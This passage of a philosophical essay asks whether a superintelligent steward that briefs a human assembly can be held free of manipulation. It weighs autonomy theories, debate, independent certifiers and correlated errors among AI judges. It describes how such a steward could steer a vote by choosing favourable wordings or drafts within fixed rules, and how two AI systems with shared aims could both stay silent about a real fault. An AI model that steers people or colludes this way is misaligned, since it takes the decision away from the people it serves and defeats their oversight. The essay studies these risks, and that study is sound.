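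This distinction doesn't match manipulation exactly, however. The person who warns you about the bridge does want you to turn back, but her warning is innocent because she changes your mind with a fact that you would want to know and that bears on your choice. A steward can also be responsible for an effect that it foresaw but didn't aim at, even if it didn't manipulate anyone. Suppose two ways of ordering a briefing are equally clear, but one leads to a vote to wait and the other to a vote to settle. The steward knows this, doesn't care, and uses whichever it wrote first. It could easily have drawn lots, so the members could fairly complain that it let its drafting habits decide the future of their civilization.

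A steward that cares about the civilization would also find it hard to foresee a result without being influenced by it. That influence is most likely when two presentations are equally good. Suppose twenty places in the briefing each have two equally clear wordings, and the steward always uses the one that favours waiting. On the generous assumptions of the earlier selection example, this would add about 11 points to the support for waiting, even though the steward never chose a worse explanation over a better one. Choosing between such wordings at random would remove the bias without making the briefing less clear.

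### The "any conclusion" test

Premise 4 may seem plausible because people often judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. Most people accept a quiet twenty-minute talk but object to keeping someone awake for days while repeating the same message. One reason is that the quiet talk often fails. A superintelligence might be able to use a quiet talk to get the same results as the harsher method.

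This suggests an *any conclusion* test. If an AI could convince anyone of anything under certain conditions, then those conditions don't restrain it, and meeting them doesn't validate what people come to believe. It would be little reassurance for the steward to point out that the members had six months, an open archive and no threats if it could have persuaded them to vote either way under those conditions.

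Conditions that fail this test are inadequate, but those that pass may still be inadequate. A steward that couldn't convince the members that fire is cold might still be able to get them to vote either way on settlement. A better test for certification is whether the steward could have got either answer to the question at hand. Judging by the persuasion experiments, it probably could for a close vote on an unfamiliar subject, but not for something people already know well.

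A steward that could have led the members to either conclusion may still have led them to the right one. Suppose that waiting and settling are equally likely to be the better choice, and that the steward can bring about either conclusion. If it always leads the members to the better choice, their conclusion is always right. If it does this 90 per cent of the time and otherwise makes them favour waiting regardless of which choice is better, a conclusion in favour of waiting is right about 91 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 67 per cent if it leads them to the better choice half the time, and to 50 per cent if it never does. The members have the same archive, six months and freedom from threats in every case. The cases differ only in how often the steward leads them to the better choice, so the members have to trust the steward in order to trust their own conclusion.

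This makes the members dependent on the steward, but it doesn't show that the steward manipulated them. A surgeon could easily kill a patient under anaesthetic, but nobody infers from this that he harmed her. A deliberation can be free of manipulation without being protected against it. People who think nobody should live under another's arbitrary power will object to the lack of protection, but their objection is to having such a steward at all and doesn't show that anything went wrong in a particular vote.

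### What theories of autonomy require

Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, have a similar problem, because outside influences affect everyone's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy tries to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it.

On one view in the entry, any cause outside a person's control undermines her autonomy if it determines what she does, and mind control is only a more noticeable case. Someone who holds this view might accept premise 4. But if upbringing and circumstances determine how people vote without the steward, those votes fail too, so the argument gives no special reason to worry about the steward. Followers of Kant reply that a person must still work out what she has reason to do, whatever the facts are, so her decision is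 up to her even if earlier events caused it. This is close to the LessWrong post's view. But the entry also allows that someone's authority over herself can become a formality, and compares this with a president whose army dictates which laws he approves.

Gerald Dworkin's account gives a more useful answer. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Dworkin requires a person to identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. He also requires *procedural independence*, meaning that nothing has influenced this identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning among the violations of procedural independence, and adds that the theory has to spell these out. A certifier therefore can't use procedural independence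 to find out whether a briefing was manipulative, because she would need to know that already. But the condition counts against premise 4, since it rules out only some kinds of influence. Vice argues that even people who meet both of Dworkin's conditions can fail to be autonomous.

John Christman's test is easier to apply because it depends on what the person herself would say. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the original version. It counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. It also requires that her lack of resistance not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

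In Christman's version, from *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the test is whether a person would feel alienated from the desire itself once she considered how it arose. He imagines someone who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. But someone can think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became.

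The assembly could run Christman's test. Before the vote takes effect, someone could tell the members how the steward chose its briefing and ask whether they stand by their votes. One member might feel used and want to start again. Another might say that the steward was obviously trying to win her over, but that its arguments were good and she would vote the same way. The second member passes, even though the steward foresaw and intended her vote. So on Christman's account premise 4 is false.

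The test may be too lenient, though. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, points out that Christman seems to rule out only deep alienation, where a person strongly rejects part of herself and can't present a settled self to others. A member who merely felt uneasy about how she came to favour waiting would then pass.

Alfred Mele's best-known case suggests that endorsing a value isn't enough to make it one's own. Brainwashers secretly give Beth, an unproductive philosopher, all the values of Ann, a very productive one, and remove any competing values. Beth reflects on her new love of hard work and embraces it as fully as Ann does, but many philosophers think that only Ann is autonomous. On Mele's account, a value isn't a person's own if it was produced by bypassing her control over her mental life and she is practically unable to shed it, unless she arranged the bypassing herself.

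Even the winning briefing would probably meet Mele's condition, since it doesn't bypass anyone's reason. The steward's schools might not meet it. Everyone acquires some values in early childhood, before they can question them, and finds them hard to shed later. If this is enough to rule out autonomy, nobody is autonomous. If it isn't, a steward that ran every school for three generations could form the basic values of all future assemblies without violating the condition. Parents form their children's values too, but parents disagree with one another, and their children grow up to meet people who were raised with different values.

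### When the steward shaped the people who approve of it

If the steward taught the members what fair treatment is, their approval of its conduct may show only that they learned what it taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general difficulty. If manipulation has tainted someone's ordinary decisions, it may also have tainted her considered judgments about them. She could reflect on those judgments to check them, but that reflection might be tainted too, and so on without end.

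Christman tries to stop this regress by saying that reflection doesn't count if distorting factors *guarantee* its result. His examples are drugs, torture, intimidation, and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The steward may well foresee that the members will approve of how it treated them, but this isn't enough to discount their approval. You can often foresee that a friend will approve of your telling her the truth, and her approval is still worth something because she would have disapproved if you had lied.

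The members' approval therefore counts to the extent that they would have withheld it from a steward that treated them worse. An outsider could look for evidence of this, such as members who have given up a view after learning how they acquired it, or who object to things the steward considers harmless. Christman's fuller conditions, as Quante quotes them, also depend on what a person would conclude if she reflected "over a variety of conditions", so a show of hands right after the steward has explained itself would count for very little.

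In *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019), Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues that people can undergo a subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination, endorse their new views on reflection, and still not be self-governing. She thinks none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain this, and suggests that they lack a condition about emotions, including whom the person depends on emotionally. The worry is plausible for people who have relied on one adviser all their lives. A member might follow every argument for settling and still be unable to bear disagreeing with the steward.

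None of this disqualifies people permanently. If hidden messages gave someone a wish to donate to charity, and he later found out, thought it over and decided that donating was worthwhile, the wish would then be his own. But the members would have to find out about the influence and think it over before the ships left.

### Three readings of the test

The impossibility argument succeeds only if "free of manipulation" means free of all influence. That standard is the easiest to check, because an examiner only has to ask whether the steward told the members anything. But no informed deliberation can meet it. Even a deliberation in which the members learned from one another and never spoke to the steward would fail.

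A more sensible standard forbids only influence that distorts the decision. A steward can meet it, and probably does whenever all fair briefings would lead to the same vote. An examiner needs a baseline to check this. If fair briefings would lead to different votes, there may be no baseline, and she could then neither pass nor fail the deliberation.

The test could instead forbid influence aimed at a result. The steward can meet this standard even in a close vote by choosing the presentation that best informs people, and choosing at random when several are equally informative. The standard has to allow warnings, which a good steward would give partly to prevent a disaster. So it should let the steward hope that the truth will change people's minds, but forbid it to choose a less informative presentation, or to choose between equally informative ones, in order to sway the vote.

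An examiner can check part of this without knowing what the steward was thinking. She can confirm that the organizers fixed the rules before anyone predicted the vote, that the briefing follows them, and that a public draw settled the ties. She can't easily tell whether two wordings the steward called equally clear were equally clear, or whether it left out a better third one. This is still the best reading to base a certificate on, and where fair briefings can be compared, she could also test for distortion.

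### What follows if nothing can pass

Anyone who still accepts the impossibility argument has to accept that a steward could follow process-based deference perfectly and still govern alone, because if no deliberation is ever sound, the steward never has to follow a decision. The problem gets worse as the steward improves, since better foresight makes premise 1 more nearly true, and people could hold only a clumsy steward to their decisions.

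However, the argument doesn't give the steward any right to rule. People presumably adopted process-based deference after a deliberation that the steward, or a system like it, had informed. If no such deliberation is sound, that one wasn't either, and the steward's mandate fails along with the assembly's vote. Overruling a vote because the steward had influenced the members would also replace a decision they partly made with one they didn't make at all.

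The steward's test should not set a standard that nobody can meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *ideal* autonomy, which perhaps nobody has, from *basic* autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. A plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, partly because autonomy protects them from paternalism. Quante likewise warns that an account that demands too much will justify paternalism. If people lose control of a decision when they fail the steward's test, the test should require only something like basic autonomy.

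### Ways to keep deference

A certifier could grade deliberations instead of passing or failing them. This fits the view, which the Encyclopedia attributes to some theorists, that autonomy has several separate dimensions and isn't all or nothing. She might report that the members understood both options well, that eighteen of twenty fair briefings would have led to the same vote, and that most members stood by their votes after learning how the steward chose its arguments. But a launch would still need a pass mark, and a steward doing the grading could push a borderline vote above or below it. Grades are more useful if the response can vary with the grade. A middling grade for a vote to settle might be enough to start building the ships, since people could stop building at any time, but not enough to launch them.

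Another option is to presume that human decisions are sound. Quante proposes that accounts of autonomy have a *default-and-challenge* structure, in which we treat people as autonomous unless someone gives a specific reason not to. The steward's ability to predict votes wouldn't be a good enough reason, because it applies to every vote.

A presumption of soundness changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 80 of 100 deliberations are sound, the steward steered the other 20, and the evidence is conclusive for half of each group. If the steward follows only decisions it can prove sound, it follows 40 and blocks 60, including 40 sound ones. If it presumes soundness and follows every decision it can't prove unsound, it follows 90, including all 80 sound ones and 10 that it steered. The presumption is a good trade for most decisions, but it may not be for a launch that nobody can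 reverse. The assembly could reasonably insist on voting again after a different briefing before it relied on the presumption.

A rule should also cover defects that the steward itself caused. If the steward could set aside a vote by proving that its own briefing had misled the members, it could brief them badly when it expected to lose, wait for the vote and then confess. The members should instead deliberate again with someone else's briefing, and the steward shouldn't get its preferred policy. In the settlement case, though, a new deliberation still means more waiting.

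Christman gives a reason for such a presumption that doesn't require people to be good at reflection. He accepts that most people know themselves less well than some theories of autonomy demand, but argues that political legitimacy still depends on treating citizens as the "fundamental representatives of their own values and commitments".

The most direct solution is to stop making deference depend on certification. The steward would then have separate duties to inform people well and to carry out what they decide, and it would have to carry out their decision even if it had informed them badly. Elections work roughly like this, since voters often have poor information and the winner takes office anyway. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* offers some support for this approach, arguing that a superintelligence can't make people's decisions for them, because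 if they wait for it to tell them what they decide, there is no decision for it to know. An assembly that always waits to hear whether its vote counts could similarly fail to decide anything.

This solution brings back the problem of people who vote in a panic or because of a false report. It also gives a steward with a preferred policy more to gain from steering, since only the vote can now stop it. Some exceptions would help if they don't depend on the steward's opinion of how well the members reasoned. For example, the rules could suspend a vote if someone forged ballots, if some members never received the briefing, or if public records contradicted a claim the briefing relied on.

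These exceptions wouldn't catch a briefing that was true but slanted. They are probably enough for decisions that people can undo, because a steered vote can do only limited damage before the next one. Before a launch, the members would also need someone other than the steward, which wrote the briefing, to hear challenges to it.

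## Checks that do not rest on the steward's word

Someone other than the steward could hear challenges to the briefing and rule on the vote. The steward would then no longer judge its own work, just as independence rules are meant to keep auditors from judging theirs. But a human certifier would know far less than the steward, so this helps only if she can judge the briefing without asking the steward about it.

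### Standards written in advance

People could give her standards that they wrote before the briefing existed. These might require that the main text include the strongest objection to each option, that a public draw settle the order, and that every member pass a test on both options. She could check all of this easily, and she would catch a steward that used the archive to hide the case for settling, but not one that followed every rule and picked the permitted briefing most likely to win. Fixed rules can also make a briefing worse, for instance by giving a reckless option as much space as a sensible one.

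Standards may also protect the certifier from her own biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests checklists for people who judge arguments between AI systems, because similar aids have made courtroom judges more consistent. In the paper's experiment, participants had to identify the culprit in a detective story. Those who cited physical evidence for their answer were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But the participants who cited it may already have been better at solving mysteries, so this doesn't show that a checklist would help.

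*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that auditors of AI judges in medicine review a random sample of cases, including ones nobody flagged, without knowing the judge's verdict. The assembly could do something similar by sealing the ballots until the certifier has ruled, so that she couldn't examine a vote more closely just because she disliked the result. This works for a human certifier but not for the steward, which could probably predict the votes.

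### A certifier as capable as the steward

The certifier could also be another AI. In an online discussion of a related idea, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined AI systems that would read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how those systems would recognize an attacker's AI that talked to Christiano for a long time, apparently about ordinary topics, to convert him to some ideology.

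Christiano thought recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker drafts many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable defender can predict the same effect. The defender can then block the message or explain the mistake it would lead the recipient to make.

He also gave a simple model in which his AI tries to estimate what he would conclude after some ideal process of deliberation. The AI can observe only what he concludes in real life, so it treats that as evidence of the ideal conclusion. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push its estimate in any predictable direction. If a message predictably changes his real conclusion, the AI knows that this conclusion is now weaker evidence.

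Suppose a certifier of this kind thinks that ideal deliberation is equally likely to favour waiting or settling, and that a vote after a fair briefing would match the ideal verdict 80 per cent of the time. A vote to wait would then make it 80 per cent confident that waiting is the ideal verdict. But suppose it knows that the winning briefing produces a vote to wait 99 per cent of the time if waiting is the ideal verdict, and 95 per cent if it isn't. The same vote now leaves it only 51 per cent confident. The steward therefore gains almost nothing by steering the vote, though the certifier is left with very little evidence about the ideal verdict.

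Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal process, and that deferring to people involves more than treating their judgments as evidence. This is a serious gap in process-based deference. A certifier that treated people's judgments only as evidence could ignore the vote if it was already confident about the ideal verdict.

Dai's main objection was that even a capable defender may be unable to detect some errors. His example was a normal-sounding conversation about what is right that an AI has optimized to lead to a particular conclusion. The conversation might depend on a philosophical mistake that neither the listener nor his AI can recognize, unless somebody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable. In the assembly, a certifier might predict exactly how far a speech will move members towards thinking that humanity should remain one people, and still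 not know whether they would be right to think so.

He also imagined a filter that would model what a person would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated her. If she changed her mind in an unexpected direction, her own AI might tell her that speaking up would increase her risk of being blocked. Moral progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. If the first filters were bad, people might never fix them, because nobody could tell an honest attempt to improve a filter from an attack on it. A certifier using this method could reject an assembly for finding a new reason to settle.

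Christiano replied that he would look at the effects of a message rather than try to work out whether its sender was compromised. But he agreed that, in the case Dai had in mind, his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter.

Christiano also described an attack that his defender might miss. The attacker thinks of several things that a person might plausibly say and sends the one that best serves its cause. The defender sees the message sent but not the ones discarded. It can tell that the messages favour one side, but not whether they do so because the attacker selected them or because the honest case for that side is strong.

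In the earlier selection example, honest messages shifted support by zero points on average, and the best of ten shifted it by about 1.54. A single honest message would shift support at least that much about 6 per cent of the time, so one such result proves little. Four honest messages would average that much about once in a thousand times, so the defender would soon become suspicious, as Christiano expected. But this check works only if the defender knows that honest messages average zero. If the case for waiting is strong, honest messages might also average 1.54 points, and the defender would see the same shift in support either way.

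Christiano thought this problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has to defer to a process that involves them. A certifier always has to defer to the assembly, so the problem arises in every vote it certifies. The certifier could write its own briefings from the same archive and compare their effects with those of the steward's briefings, but it would need to be about as capable as the steward.

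### A weaker system as the checker

Tarsney thinks weaker AI systems could help. He proposes *defensive systems* that would detect misleading statements by other AI systems, add useful context, and look for patterns across all of a particular model's output. To train one, researchers could find out what people conclude after a long investigation and reward the system when its comments move others towards the same conclusions. This would be expensive, but they would have to do it only once for each generation of AI.

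Tarsney would support these systems with three disclosure rules. AI-generated text would have to come with the name of the exact model that wrote it, the prompt, and the model's full, unedited output. These rules would expose a political campaign that asked a chatbot to mislead voters or quoted it selectively. They would reveal less about the steward, because everyone knows which system wrote the briefing and its instructions may have been innocent. A stronger rule could require the steward to publish every draft it considered, so that the certifier could see the discarded messages. But a superintelligence could probably compare drafts without writing them down, and nobody could tell whether the published record was complete.

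Tarsney gives two reasons why a defensive system might cope with a more capable AI. It is usually easier to lead people towards what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions than away from it, and a deceiver has to keep its falsehoods consistent, whereas true statements are always consistent. He would also give the defensive system full information about the AI it monitors, keep that AI ignorant of its surroundings, and test it in thousands of simulated situations, erasing its memory after each.

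These advantages mostly disappear when the steward means well. A well-meaning steward has no lies to keep consistent, and if different fair briefings would lead to different votes, members would find either conclusion equally natural. People also can't keep a system ignorant of its surroundings while it runs their civilization. Tarsney himself warns that a dangerous AI might need only one or two successful deceptions, and the assembly may hold only one vote on leaving Earth.

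He prefers *non-agentic* checkers, which answer questions without pursuing goals of their own and so would have no stake in the vote. Such a checker could confirm a calculation about the shielding if the steward published the data, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But it couldn't notice that the steward had left out a discovery nobody else had made. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability was too large. So a non-agentic checker would probably catch many errors in what a superintelligence said, but few of its important omissions.

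### Opposed advisers

A second adviser that argued for settling would have a reason to find whatever the steward left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with debaters that could read a text the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the weaker judges, and helped them more when the researchers optimized the debaters for persuasiveness. The result may not carry over to an assembly, whose members have opinions of their own and may already have much of the evidence.

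In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. With two AI advisers arguing opposite sides, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When participants started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49.3 per cent kept their answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to one likely cause of the worse results with a single adviser. In an earlier experiment, many errors arose because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and an opponent could have pointed this out.

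However, participants in Rahman and colleagues' study were right about 84 per cent of the time when a single adviser was right, and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If they kept responding in the same way, they would do better with a single adviser than with the debate as long as that adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. The steward is presumably right much more often than that, so by appointing an opponent, the assembly might give up some accuracy in order to depend less on the steward.

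*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of debate extends to scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In experiments with 507 people, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate between opposed advisers, which is only a little better than guessing between two answers. After talking to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could have been chance. Groups that voted without discussion did better, going from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Separate groups discussed the debate afterwards, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy further.

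Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop could have been due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A panel of weaker models would therefore be a risky substitute for a human certifier.

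Liu and colleagues tested whether style could win a debate. They had AI systems argue about who was guilty in detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to use tricks such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Among 369 participants, this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 per cent of participants could tell which side had been manipulated. The researchers had kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so rhetoric may usually have a smaller effect. Still, an opponent's reply doesn't remove the effect of style, and a superintelligence could probably find more effective tricks.

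Opposition may not require a long debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared an AI adviser arguing alone for its own answer with the same adviser facing a critic, on programming and logic problems that the judge could see. The critic improved an AI judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it recognized wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

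This suggests that a critic weaker than the steward could still help, because it only has to be better than the members. But these experiments used the same model as critic and adviser, so they don't show how much weaker than the adviser a critic can be and still help. Elasky and colleagues also cite research finding that debate and other forms of oversight succeed less often as the system under examination grows stronger. And on a question of values, the members could not check the critic's claims by running a program or inspecting a grid.

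### Whether a second superintelligence would be independent

A second superintelligence could match the steward's ability, but it might make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made the same errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

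Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of *effective judges*:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, which had a correlation of 0.39 and so counted as about 2.2 judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

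More recent models' errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, any number of judges would count as fewer than two independent ones. If the steward's errors were this correlated with another superintelligence's, and each missed one faulty briefing in ten, about 6 in 100 would get past both, compared with 1 in 100 if their errors were independent.

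It isn't clear how much a different developer would help. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same developer and from different ones. These studies also don't establish why capable models err alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as it becomes less independent. Superintelligences might differ from each other more than current models do, but that is probably less likely if they learned from records that the steward wrote.

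Weaker systems can add independence that a second strong one lacks. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effective judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A certifier might therefore use small, dissimilar models to decide which briefings need a closer look, without letting them outvote the stronger ones.

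Two systems that make different errors can also share aims. A second superintelligence that cared about the civilization and also thought waiting was right would have a reason to let the winning briefing through. If it preferred settling, it would expose the steward's omissions but might steer the members toward settling. Even if the two systems disagreed on this question, both might fail to mention the option of waiting ten years, and both might want people to keep relying on AI advice. Developers could test for shared errors by planting faults in sample briefings, but two systems with the same aims might both report the planted faults and still stay silent about a real one. People would also have to trust two superintelligences instead of one.

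### Assemblies without the steward

Some assemblies could take advice only from human experts. If they voted the same way as the assembly that the steward briefed, the briefing probably didn't decide the result. If they voted differently, the steward could have steered its assembly or given it better information. Using deliberative polls as a baseline leaves the same ambiguity.

The organizers could look for the cause by adding information a piece at a time. Suppose the assemblies without the steward vote to settle and the briefed ones vote to wait. The organizers could then give the first group only the briefing's evidence that the shielding will fail. If most of these assemblies change their votes, that evidence, which engineers can test, accounts for most of the difference. If hardly any do, something else in the briefing persuaded the briefed members, and the certifier should keep looking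 for it.

This check misses anything all the members learned from the steward before they met. It also requires them to avoid a system they may use every day, and some of the assemblies will deliberate without facts they need.

### Parallel assemblies with different briefings

The organizers could instead vary the briefing. Suppose they recruit twenty assemblies of a hundred members each and split them at random into two groups of ten. Every assembly gets the same briefing, but one group reads about the benefits of settlement before the risks, and the other reads about the risks first. Nine of the ten benefits-first assemblies approve settlement, but only three of the ten risks-first assemblies do.

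*Fisher's exact test* shows how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if order made no difference. Twelve of the twenty assemblies approved, and there are 125,970 ways to choose twelve assemblies out of twenty. In 2,490 of these, the benefits-first group contains at least nine of the twelve or at most three. That is about 2 per cent, so the organizers have fairly good evidence that the order affected the vote. The size of the effect is much less certain. The observed gap is 60 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be from about 17 to 81.

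Speaking order could plausibly affect people's answers. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

The test has to count each assembly as one observation, because people who deliberate together influence one another. Counting the 2,000 members separately would make the organizers overconfident. Hossain and colleagues show the same mistake with panels of AI judges. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, a difference looked statistically significant only because the test treated every judge's vote as independent.

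The experiment shows that the vote depended on order, but it can't detect a bias common to both briefings. If both versions understate the chance that the shielding will fail, all twenty assemblies will underestimate it. If all twenty had then voted to settle, the result would have looked reassuring. A steward that knew about the experiment could write a briefing with the same slant in either order. To find such a bias, the organizers would need briefings by different authors who didn't all learn about the subject from the steward.

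The experiment also doesn't show which order is fair. Overall, 60 per cent of the assemblies approved settlement, but only because the organizers used each order equally often. If they had given fifteen assemblies the benefits-first version, they could have expected about 75 per cent to approve.

Detecting smaller effects would take far more assemblies. If one order led to approval 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, an experiment with twenty assemblies would detect the difference only about one time in twenty. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 assemblies, or 20,000 members. That is a modest effort for an irreversible decision by a whole civilization, but far too much for routine decisions.

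### Delay and reconsideration

A second vote could reveal influence that wears off. In the persuasion experiments, about 15 per cent of the AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. Suppose the steward raised support for waiting from 45 to 55 per cent and the members then had no contact with it for a year. If its influence faded to the same degree, support would fall to about 46.5 per cent and the result would change.

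But people also forget good reasons. A member who understood the shielding problem one year may remember it only vaguely the next, so a changed vote doesn't prove that the steward manipulated anyone. An unchanged vote doesn't rule out manipulation either, because beliefs people have held since childhood won't fade in a year.

Christiano favours a much longer delay for moral questions. He hopes people can put off the hardest ones until they are through a dangerous period of rapid technological change, though he worries that they will go on arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them from manipulation. The assembly could postpone some questions, such as how to govern the colonies, but postponing the launch would itself be a decision to wait, at least for now.

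Repeated votes can also favour one side. Suppose each vote independently has a 60 per cent chance of going for settlement. If a launch requires two votes in favour, a year apart, its chance falls to 36 per cent. If the fifty-year wait also requires two votes, with a third held if the first two disagree, settlement has about a 65 per cent chance. The organizers should set the number of votes before the first one, so that neither the steward nor the losing side can ask for another year.
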